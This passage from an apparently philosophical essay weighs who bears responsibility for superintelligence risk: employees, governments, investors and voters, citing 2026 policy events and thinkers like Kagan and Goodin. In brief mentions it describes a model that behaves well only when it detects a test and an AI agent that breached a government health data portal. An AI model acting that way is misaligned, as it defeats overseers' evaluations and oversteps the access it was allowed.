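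In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people with influence over AI about responsibility for keeping its development safe and democratic. The interviewees worked at research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. They didn't agree on who should bear this responsibility, but influence emerged as an important basis for assigning it. Several also thought about responsibility in terms of the practical steps it would require. Interviews of this kind can show how people reason, but not how common each view is. People may also understate their own influence if they know that responsibility comes with it.

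Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, used her inside knowledge in the way Hedlund and Persson recommend. In 2021 she gave internal documents to regulators and journalists and told the US Senate that the company knew its products were harming people. She said that attempts to fix the problems from inside had failed. Outsiders couldn't have obtained the company's research without someone like her, so her position gave her a duty that an equally worried user didn't have.

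### Acting together

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

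The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this a strength, because people who disagree about how serious the danger is can still agree to prepare for it. The signatories did disagree, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

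Signers risked very little. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it himself. Signing does much less to fulfill a chief executive's duty than an engineer's, because a chief executive can also slow his own company, while an engineer is asking for something she can't bring about alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added a comment saying he would like the companies to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

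Workers' petitions don't always reach the people who decide. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Truman didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Google's staff had more success in 2018. Thousands of them objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

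Staff can put more pressure on a company by refusing to work than by signing a letter. Suppose a training run needs at least 60 of a company's 100 pretraining researchers. One researcher who refuses will lose her job without stopping the run, but 41 can stop it. They could each sign a pledge that takes effect only when the 41st person signs, and a lawyer could keep the names secret until then. That way, nobody would have to risk her career for a protest too small to stop the run.

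Such a pledge would still stop only one company, and its rivals might hire the people who refused. It would work better if researchers at several companies signed. Researchers may not have this power for long, because a company that automates AI research will need fewer of them to agree to each run. If they expect to want this power in a few years, they should organise while the companies still depend on them.

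### Protection for whistleblowers

The researchers who know most about a company's failings may have signed contracts that forbid them to warn the public. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after a public outcry. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has discontinued and no longer enforces.

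California's SB 53 forbids frontier companies from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, although he may see a danger before the safety team does. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and most of what worries these researchers is legal.

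Neither law would clearly protect someone who posts a warning on social media. That limit is partly justified, since a careless post could reveal how to steal or misuse a model. But legislators could protect any employee, whatever her job title, who reports in good faith to a regulator that can keep the report confidential.

### When speaking out, refusing or leaving becomes a duty

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, proposed a test for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. Under it, an employee may go public if the danger is serious, she has told her manager, and she has tried the company's other internal channels. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm.

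This test is too demanding for superintelligence. Nobody has documents proving that a future system will kill people, and a training run could finish before an employee had tried every channel. Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), bases the duty on complicity instead. On his account, an employee must speak out if she has good reason to believe that her organisation is doing serious wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. She doesn't have to show that speaking out will succeed. A less demanding test will produce more false alarms, but a mistaken confidential report to a regulator does little damage.

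A researcher who discovers that a half-trained model behaves well only when it detects a test should tell the people in charge of the run at once, because she loses little by doing so and they may not know. If the chief executive carries on without telling the directors, the researcher should go to the directors or the safety committee, and then to a regulator. If these people do nothing, she is justified in warning the public, and she can say that a safeguard has failed without explaining how to defeat it.

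The duty to refuse arises first for tasks that are themselves deceptive. If a manager asks an engineer to record a failed test as a pass, she must refuse even if a colleague will do it, because she would be the one lying. For ordinary tasks on a dangerous project, though, she might reasonably refuse some and accept others. She could decline to make the model more capable but still repair the monitoring software for a run she opposes, since the run would be more dangerous without it.

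Leaving is usually the greatest sacrifice for the employee, and it also ends her influence inside the company. A safety researcher should leave when the company has stopped acting on her findings, or when her presence mainly reassures outsiders. Someone who trains larger models and believes her company is wrong to build them has much less reason to stay, since her work adds to the danger and does little to reduce it. She should normally move to other work or resign. Both would be wise to write down their conditions for leaving before they start the job and give a copy to a friend outside the industry, because a few years of good pay among people who share the company's view could change what seems reasonable to them.

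Resigning is much harder for some employees than for others. A senior researcher with millions of dollars can leave immediately. An engineer on an American H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days after leaving her job to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country. She may also have children in school in the United States. These difficulties may excuse her for staying longer than she thinks right, but they wouldn't excuse her for falsifying test results.

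## What is a state responsible for?

A government can forbid a training run, require a licence for it, pay for it or take it over. It can also limit how long an engineer who resigns over the run has to find another employer, as the United States does by giving H-1B visa holders 60 days. Companies can persuade or outcompete each other, but only a state can impose rules on a developer who rejects them. States can also bind one another by treaty, which is the closest anyone comes to controlling the whole AI race.

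A state may have powers that no single official holds. The United States, for example, may have the power to seize a frontier AI company even if its president doesn't. In 1952 President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't authorised it.

### Building, permitting and failing to negotiate

If a government laboratory trains a superintelligent system, or a company does so under government direction, the state is responsible in the way any developer is. Its responsibility is less clear when it only funds the work. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States wasn't legally responsible for everything done by the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, because it hadn't controlled their operations. But the court also ruled that the United States had itself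 broken the law by arming and training them. Similarly, a government that funds a reckless AI company is responsible for funding it, even if the company made the reckless decisions.

A state that only permits a training run still supports it, because its police would arrest a protester who broke into the data centre to stop the run, and its courts enforce the contracts for the chips. Governments often take a more active part by encouraging the work. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and to stop American companies building them abroad.

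No state can make a treaty alone, so its duty can only be to make a serious attempt. Members of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a similar duty when they promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament "in good faith". For AI, good faith would mean making offers a rival could accept, answering the rival's offers and being willing to accept limits too. A government that offers only terms that would preserve its own lead forever isn't negotiating in good faith. If the rival rejects every reasonable offer, the rival is to blame for the lack of a treaty, but the first state is still responsible for what it then builds or permits.

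### Citizens and outsiders

Most people think a government owes special care to its own citizens, who pay its taxes and obey its laws. The philosopher David Miller argues that sharing a national life creates obligations, somewhat as friendship does. Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) argues instead that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that these duties are easier to fulfil if each state looks after particular people, just as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. On this view, a state may help its own citizens first, but it may not harm people in other countries.

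Goodin also points out that states may do some things to citizens that they may not do to foreigners. A government may take a citizen's farm for a reservoir if it pays compensation, but it may not flood a farm across the border. So a government may do more for its citizens than for other people, but that doesn't mean it may endanger other people for its citizens' benefit.

Suppose the government of a country of 340 million people could allow an early launch of superintelligence that would save 4 million of its citizens from disease but raise the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. The added risk amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths at home and 76.6 million abroad. If the government counted only its citizens, it would allow the launch. To justify the launch while also counting foreigners, it would have to value a foreigner's life at less than about 1/128 of a citizen's.

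This conflict arises because the benefits stay within the country. If the cures reached every country equally, foreigners would gain as much as citizens for the same risk, and a patriotic government would make the same decision as an impartial one.

Some legal theorists argue that states are trustees of humanity. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti says states used to be like families in separate mansions but are now like families in a crowded apartment building. A government whose decisions affect outsiders should therefore listen to them and take their interests into account. In his view, it may give priority to its own citizens, but it may not ignore harm to outsiders that it could avoid without any loss to those citizens.

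Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent's broader theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) is, roughly, that international law entrusts states with their powers on behalf of both their own people and humanity. A state that abuses those powers in ways that harm outsiders would therefore exceed its authority.

Humanity's interests conflict. Trustees face this problem on a smaller scale when they manage a house for a widow during her life and for her children after that. They have to be fair to both, so they can't sell parts of the house to pay for the widow's holidays. By analogy, a state can't risk the interests of future generations just because people alive today would benefit. But the analogy doesn't show how much risk is fair.

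A state might also use trusteeship as an excuse to dominate others. After the First World War, the League of Nations called the government of certain former German and Ottoman territories "a sacred trust of civilisation", and Britain and France ruled many people there who hadn't chosen them. A government could make a similar claim by saying it had to win the race to superintelligence for humanity's sake, so it is safer to use trusteeship to limit a state's powers than to justify expanding them.

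### From smelter fumes to training runs

International law already restricts what states may let private companies do to people abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay for the damage the company caused, and the tribunal set rules for running the smelter.

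Judges have since extended this duty beyond fumes. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 concerned mines in Albanian waters that had killed more than 40 British sailors. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, even though nobody proved that Albania had laid them. In a 2010 ruling on a pulp mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina, the court said a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that might cause serious harm across a border.

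In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on dangerous activities in general. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. Under the articles, a state should require its approval before a hazardous project goes ahead, assess the project's risks, and notify and consult the countries it might affect. States haven't turned the articles into a treaty, but some of these duties already bind them as customary law.

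This duty would cover a private training run. Private ownership didn't protect Canada from responsibility, and a small chance of killing everyone counts as a low probability of disastrous harm. A government also can't excuse itself on the grounds that other countries contribute to the danger. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies, although no state causes climate change alone.

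The main legal obstacle is that the 2001 articles cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences". A government could argue that a data centre sends nothing across the border but information. This seems a weak defence if the information shuts down a hospital's ventilators, but no court has decided the question. The danger is also hard to prove, because experts disagree about it and nobody can measure it as the tribunal measured sulphur. The duty requires only reasonable care, so a state that licensed and tested a system properly might not have broken the law even if a disaster followed.

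The duty might also apply to smaller incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nobody was physically hurt, so the 2001 articles probably wouldn't apply. The Corfu Channel principle fits better because it concerns what a state knowingly allows on its territory. If the agent ran on American servers, the United States could say it hadn't known about the first breach, but it would have less excuse for a second.

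A state that broke this duty might never have to appear in court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The duty is therefore most useful as a guide before a training run, when a government can still assess the danger, consult other countries and refuse permission.

### Does rivalry leave a state any choice?

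Governments in a race tend to say that they can't be this cautious. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is short for "super intelligence", his new name for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We must stay ahead", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Bessent argued that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier.

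This is a reason to have good defences, but it doesn't show that the United States must go as fast as it can. Trump also says his country is leading "by a lot", which, if true, gives it some time to spare. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the United States has less time than Trump suggests.

A state could halt on condition that its rival halts too. Whether this makes sense depends on how likely the rival is to cheat and how much damage cheating would do. Suppose a government estimates its chances of disaster as follows, counting both human extinction and domination by the rival:

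| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The state halts** | 5% | 30% |
| **The state continues** | 15% | 20% |

On these figures, halting is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to halt too. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the state to restart its own work, which lowers the 30% to 22%. Halting is then better if the rival is more than about 17% likely to halt. So inspections can make an agreement worthwhile even between governments that distrust each other. They also make compliance more likely, because a rival has less to gain by cheating.

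The answer changes if the government thinks racing alone would be safer than a joint halt. If the 15% were 3%, continuing would be better whatever the rival did, and only a penalty for cheating could make an agreement hold. "Whoever wins SI wins" makes sense on that assumption, although the winner gains nothing from a system it can't control.

The success of arms control has depended partly on whether states could check each other's compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991.

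An agreement on AI would be easier to verify than one on germs but harder than one on missiles. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need enormous numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. But better algorithms may let developers achieve the same results with smaller runs, and inspectors with enough access to verify an agreement may also be able to steal secrets. A limit on the largest runs therefore looks feasible sooner than a ban on all research towards superintelligence.

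States have made partial agreements of this kind before. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they couldn't agree on inspections.

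Until a state can verify that a rival has stopped, it may be justified in not stopping completely, but it can do a lot in the meantime. It can find out what large training runs are under way on its territory, require the tests it would want its rival to require, and pay for research on verification. It can also announce what evidence would persuade it to stop. None of this requires the rival's cooperation, and most of it would hardly slow the leading companies.

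*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that policymakers practise by solving existing coordination problems. It also mentions the more drastic option of favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. That might prevent a catastrophic race, but nobody could restrain the winner, and rivals who learned of the plan would have a strong reason to race harder.

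### What governments did in 2026

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The strictest duties normally apply once a model's training uses 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

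These powers depend mainly on a company wanting European customers. The Act doesn't cover a system a company trains in Texas and never offers in Europe, and it exempts AI built only for military or national security purposes. Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, found that competition was the primary value in the process that led to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and that AGI gradually dropped out of the discussion. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, does treat loss of control as a risk companies should assess.

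In the United States, individual states have done more than Congress to regulate AI. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028. But the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

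The penalties are also small. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives the maximum as 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned 3 million dollars in revenue about every 24 minutes on average. The law's main value may be the information it gives officials, since companies must report critical safety incidents to them within 72 hours.

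The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. In the text quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

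The one-page accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The companies promise to fix any problems they find, but not to stop training if they can't. In the accord's words, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Trump said the companies understand that "they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

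Companies are responsible too, but a government can't get rid of its own responsibility by assigning it to them. If Anthropic broke the accord, no official could use the accord to fine or stop the company. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later. The accord would be easier to defend as a first draft of such a law than as a substitute for one.

The administration has also arranged voluntary government reviews of advanced models. In June, Trump signed an order requiring officials to complete a framework for these reviews by 1 August. They did, but the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations argued that the public must be able to oversee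 the government's reviews too. Some test details should stay secret because they could help an attacker, but the government could still publish the standards companies have to meet.

The United States and China have agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. In May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together so that AI serves the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement sounds like trusteeship, but it did not commit China to anything specific.

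In September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this as the seventh of eight results.

An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a rogue AI agent from starting a war by mistake. But Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, points out that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. A domestic reporting law would therefore help both Americans and foreigners.

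According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details.

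EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Xi hasn't publicly offered to limit Chinese training runs, although his position sounds more cautious than Trump's.

A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Such restrictions can allow more time for safety research, but only if American companies use the time for that research. They may also convince Chinese officials that the United States wants to win the race rather than slow it down.

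Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far their governments have announced talks about accidents, testing and military use, but no negotiations on whether or how fast anyone should build superintelligence. Trump says he is open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. A serious limit on the largest training runs might well destroy that much value.

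### Legal permission and lobbying

Where laws are weak, a company might say that it has done nothing illegal and that any remaining danger is the government's fault. This defence is strongest when an independent regulator has seen all the evidence and approved the specific act. For example, a drug company that ran honest trials and won approval is less to blame for a rare side effect than one that skipped the trials.

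No American regulator makes that kind of decision about training runs. A run can be legal without anybody having found it safe, because no law forbids it. The company also usually knows more about the danger than legislators do. Even a licence wouldn't settle what the company owes people in other countries, since the government that issued it doesn't represent them.

Leaded petrol shows how little legal permission can mean. In 1925, after several workers who made the lead additive had died of lead poisoning, the US Public Health Service held a conference on the additive and the manufacturer suspended sales. The next year, a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further studies. Sales resumed, the industry paid for most of the research over the following decades, and the United States didn't completely ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996. The manufacturers could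 say that the government had allowed their product, but they also controlled much of the evidence it relied on.

A company has even less excuse if it helped create the gap in the law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker accused politicians in Washington of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. If he is right, those politicians are to blame for giving in, but the companies that pressed them can't use the missing laws as a defence.

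Not all lobbying shifts responsibility back to a company in this way. Anthropic supported Illinois's bill, while TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill's audits would require private firms to make highly subjective judgements. TechNet's concern is reasonable, and legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. A company that gives them accurate evidence and argues openly for a better rule has done nothing wrong, even if the law turns out weaker as a result.

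A company's executives are partly responsible for the lack of a law, as well as for whatever they do without it, if the company hides its own test results, threatens to leave a state over a rule it could easily follow, or spends heavily to defeat politicians who propose safeguards. If they helped defeat a bill requiring outside tests of dangerous models, for instance, they couldn't excuse launching an untested model by saying that nobody had required the tests.

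## What do investors, customers and voters owe when each has so little influence?

Voters elect the politicians who pass or block safety laws, and investors and customers supply the money that AI companies spend. Almost none of them could change what happens alone. If one person sells her shares, cancels her chatbot subscription or stays home on election day, the next system will almost certainly come out on the same date. But if enough people did the same, companies would have to scale back their plans and politicians would lose their seats.

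Even an act that raises the risk of human extinction by one in a billion adds eight expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, so it matters a great deal whether a person's influence is tiny or zero.

### Crates of chickens and drops of water

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that an act that seems to change nothing often has a small chance of changing a lot. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average she causes one extra chicken to suffer, just as she would if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it.

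The reasoning works for any number of people. If *n* people do something and one of their acts triggers a harm of size *B*, each has a 1/*n* chance of triggering it, so each person's expected harm is *B*/*n*. If the acts also produce benefits that add up to *g*, each act produces *g*/*n*. Whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit, each act does more harm than good on average.

Kagan doesn't simply give everyone an equal share of the result. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each got credit for five lives, the fifth could claim that she was right to join the others instead of saving a drowning stranger by herself.

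In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Mark Budolfson argues that the expected-value answer often can't explain why real purchases would be wrong. One reason is that waste and spare stock can absorb a small change in sales. If the butcher throws away unsold chickens every week and the farm plans its flocks a year ahead, the shopper's chance of affecting the farm may be far below 1 in 25.

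Some contributions clearly make no difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another a ten-dollar bill, and a third only a quarter. Whatever the others put in, the quarter won't buy another bar. Nefsky thinks the third passer-by has no moral reason to add the quarter just to take part.

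She contrasts this with a case of Parfit's, in which ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart, to be shared equally among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man one more drop, probably too little to notice. Nefsky thinks a pint can still help relieve the men's thirst because the outcome is still open, even if no single pint makes the difference between one level of suffering and another. If Bill Gates had a machine ready to fill the cart regardless of what anyone gave, there would be less reason to add a pint, and perhaps none.

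*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending Kagan's approach, replies that philosophers misdescribe such cases. It argues that either many of the pints help very slightly or a few help a lot, and that the expected benefit of each pint is about the same either way.

This dispute matters less for superintelligence than for relieving thirst, because a law either passes or fails and a company either starts a training run or doesn't. Investors, customers and voters should therefore ask how likely they are to change the outcome of such a decision.

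### One vote and 40 lives

A hypothetical election shows how much a single vote might matter. Suppose 5 million people vote in an American state, and polls suggest that one presidential candidate will get between 48% and 52% of the vote. If each of the 200,000 possible totals in that range is equally likely, the chance of a tie that one more vote would break is 1 in 200,000. If there is also a 1 in 50 chance that this state decides the presidency, one voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding who becomes president.

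Now suppose this candidate's AI policy would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 5 percentage points. That amounts to 400 million fewer expected deaths among 8 billion people. The voter's expected contribution is

1/10,000,000 × 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 40 lives.

The 1 in 10 million figure is realistic for some voters. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated odds of about that size for the most closely fought states in the 2008 presidential election, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. At the average odds, the vote is worth about seven lives. In a state where one party always wins easily, it may be worth a small fraction of a life.

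A single vote can still affect who wins an election, though some people object that lawyers would fight over any result close enough for one vote to decide. In 2000, the official margin in Florida was 537 votes, and the dispute ended in the Supreme Court. Such disputes spread a vote's chance of changing the outcome across many possible margins, because each vote added to a lead makes a recount or a successful lawsuit slightly less likely.

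The 5-point figure is much more doubtful. A president who promises a law may not get it through Congress, and the law may not work. If the chance of getting the full benefit is only 1 in 10, the vote is worth four lives.

The voter may also be wrong about which candidate is safer. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her candidate would cut the risk by 5 points and a 40% chance that he would raise it by 5 points. The expected benefit of her vote falls from 40 lives to 8. If she reads more about the policies and becomes 70% sure that he would cut the risk, the benefit doubles to 16, so an evening of reading can do as much good as the vote itself. Someone who has no idea which candidate is safer has no reason of this kind to vote.

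The policy could also cause deaths by delaying superintelligence. If it postponed superintelligence by five years, and superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time, about 310 million people would die because of the delay. The net benefit would be 90 million lives, or nine for each vote. With a seven-year delay, the policy would do more harm than good. A voter who expects AI to bring quick cures and little danger could use the same arithmetic to support the other candidate.

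Some philosophers think it is reasonable to ignore very small probabilities, and this voter has only a 1 in 200 million chance of saving everyone. But even if the estimate of 40 expected lives were a hundred times too high, an hour at the polling station would still save 0.4 expected lives, which is more than most people can achieve in an hour. A citizen in a contested state who thinks AI might kill everyone therefore has a strong duty to inform herself and vote, which she doesn't fulfil by telling a pollster that AI should slow down.

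### Where an investor's money goes

Investors affect a company very differently depending on whether they buy new shares or existing ones. Before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, of which about 956 million were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale. Anyone who bought when trading opened, at $111.50 a share, paid an earlier owner, not Anthropic.

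Someone who bought 100 new shares for $8,300 supplied about one ten-millionth of what Anthropic received. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Anthropic responded to demand by raising the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. At $83 each, the extra shares were worth about $12.9 billion. Investors' orders together triggered this larger sale, just as sales of single chickens lead a shop to order another crate. Most individual orders probably changed nothing, and the buyer might say that another investor would have taken her place, but her order was still part of the demand that Anthropic responded to.

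Even so, her effect on the danger was probably smaller than her share of the money, because Anthropic already had more than $130 billion. The people who funded frontier companies early, when money was scarce, had much more influence. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) argues that an investor does the most good by funding a worthwhile project that nobody else would fund, and little by refusing to fund a profitable one, since others will step in. By the same reasoning, someone who backs a reckless start-up that every other investor has turned down bears much more responsibility for it than someone who joins a share offering with plenty of other buyers.

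### Selling shares or voting them

People who object to a company often sell its shares. Selling can hurt the company only indirectly, by lowering the share price until other investors want to buy. The company then has to offer investors a higher return when it raises money, and this higher cost of capital may make some of its projects unprofitable.

Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that when socially conscious investors avoid a company's shares, its cost of capital rises by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of new capital. These investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The shares they avoid rise and fall almost in step with the rest of the market, so other investors need little inducement to hold more of them. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would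 need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices barely moved when companies joined or left a leading social index.

The estimate depends on how much money is counted as socially conscious. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk says that even a trade group's generous count raises the effect only to 8 basis points. By contrast, Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a 2019 study in which each standard deviation worse a company scored on environmental and social measures went with expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. But investors may demand those returns because such companies face more lawsuits and regulation, not because anyone has sold their shares in protest. None of these figures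 is about AI companies, which are few and may be harder to replace in a portfolio.

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare selling shares with voting on company decisions. In their model, a company can pay to stop polluting, and each investor gives some weight to other people's welfare. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and spare other people $2 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If she cares about strangers a thousandth as much as about herself, the net social gain of $1 billion is worth $1 million to her, so she votes for the measure. If most shareholders care at least this much, the vote produces the best result for society.

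Selling shares requires much more public spirit than voting them. Selfish investors buy the shares that responsible ones sell, which weakens the effect of selling. Nobody sells and no company changes unless the most responsible investors are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost. Selling works better than voting only when most shareholders are purely selfish. It can also push companies into clean-ups that cost more than the damage they prevent.

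### Who gained influence when Anthropic sold shares

Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholders can force a company to obey their vote, but Anthropic's shareholders can't. The founders hold a majority of general votes, including votes on shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They could defeat a proposal to pause training even if every other shareholder supported it.

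*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that small investors could buy up to 20% of the shares in the offering. The shares gave them a chance to profit but almost no power.

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon were among the investors that put in another $26 billion privately, according to Israel National News. The class of stock Anthropic intends mainly for strategic partners carries no general vote either, NDTV Profit reports. But some of these companies have influence apart from any shareholder vote, because they supply the chips and data centres that Anthropic depends on.

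Anthropic gained the most freedom. On the day trading began, Dario Amodei said the company would pace its training and "not bend to either business or political pressure", and that the money strengthened its resolve. But investors who want more caution than the founders do cannot require it.

Shareholders may achieve more at the companies that supply Anthropic and its rivals. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia give every ordinary share one vote, and no founder controls a majority of the votes. Shareholders could demand that these companies attach safety conditions to the money, chips and computing power they provide.

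Millions of savers own these companies through index funds, which buy every company on a list. A saver can't remove one company from the fund, and the fund's manager normally casts the votes. But some managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, let investors in certain funds choose how the manager votes their shares. Choosing takes a few minutes, so a saver who worries about AI should do it if she can. Expecting her to give up her pension plan would be unreasonable, because selling would have only a tiny effect.

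### Profiting from a wrong

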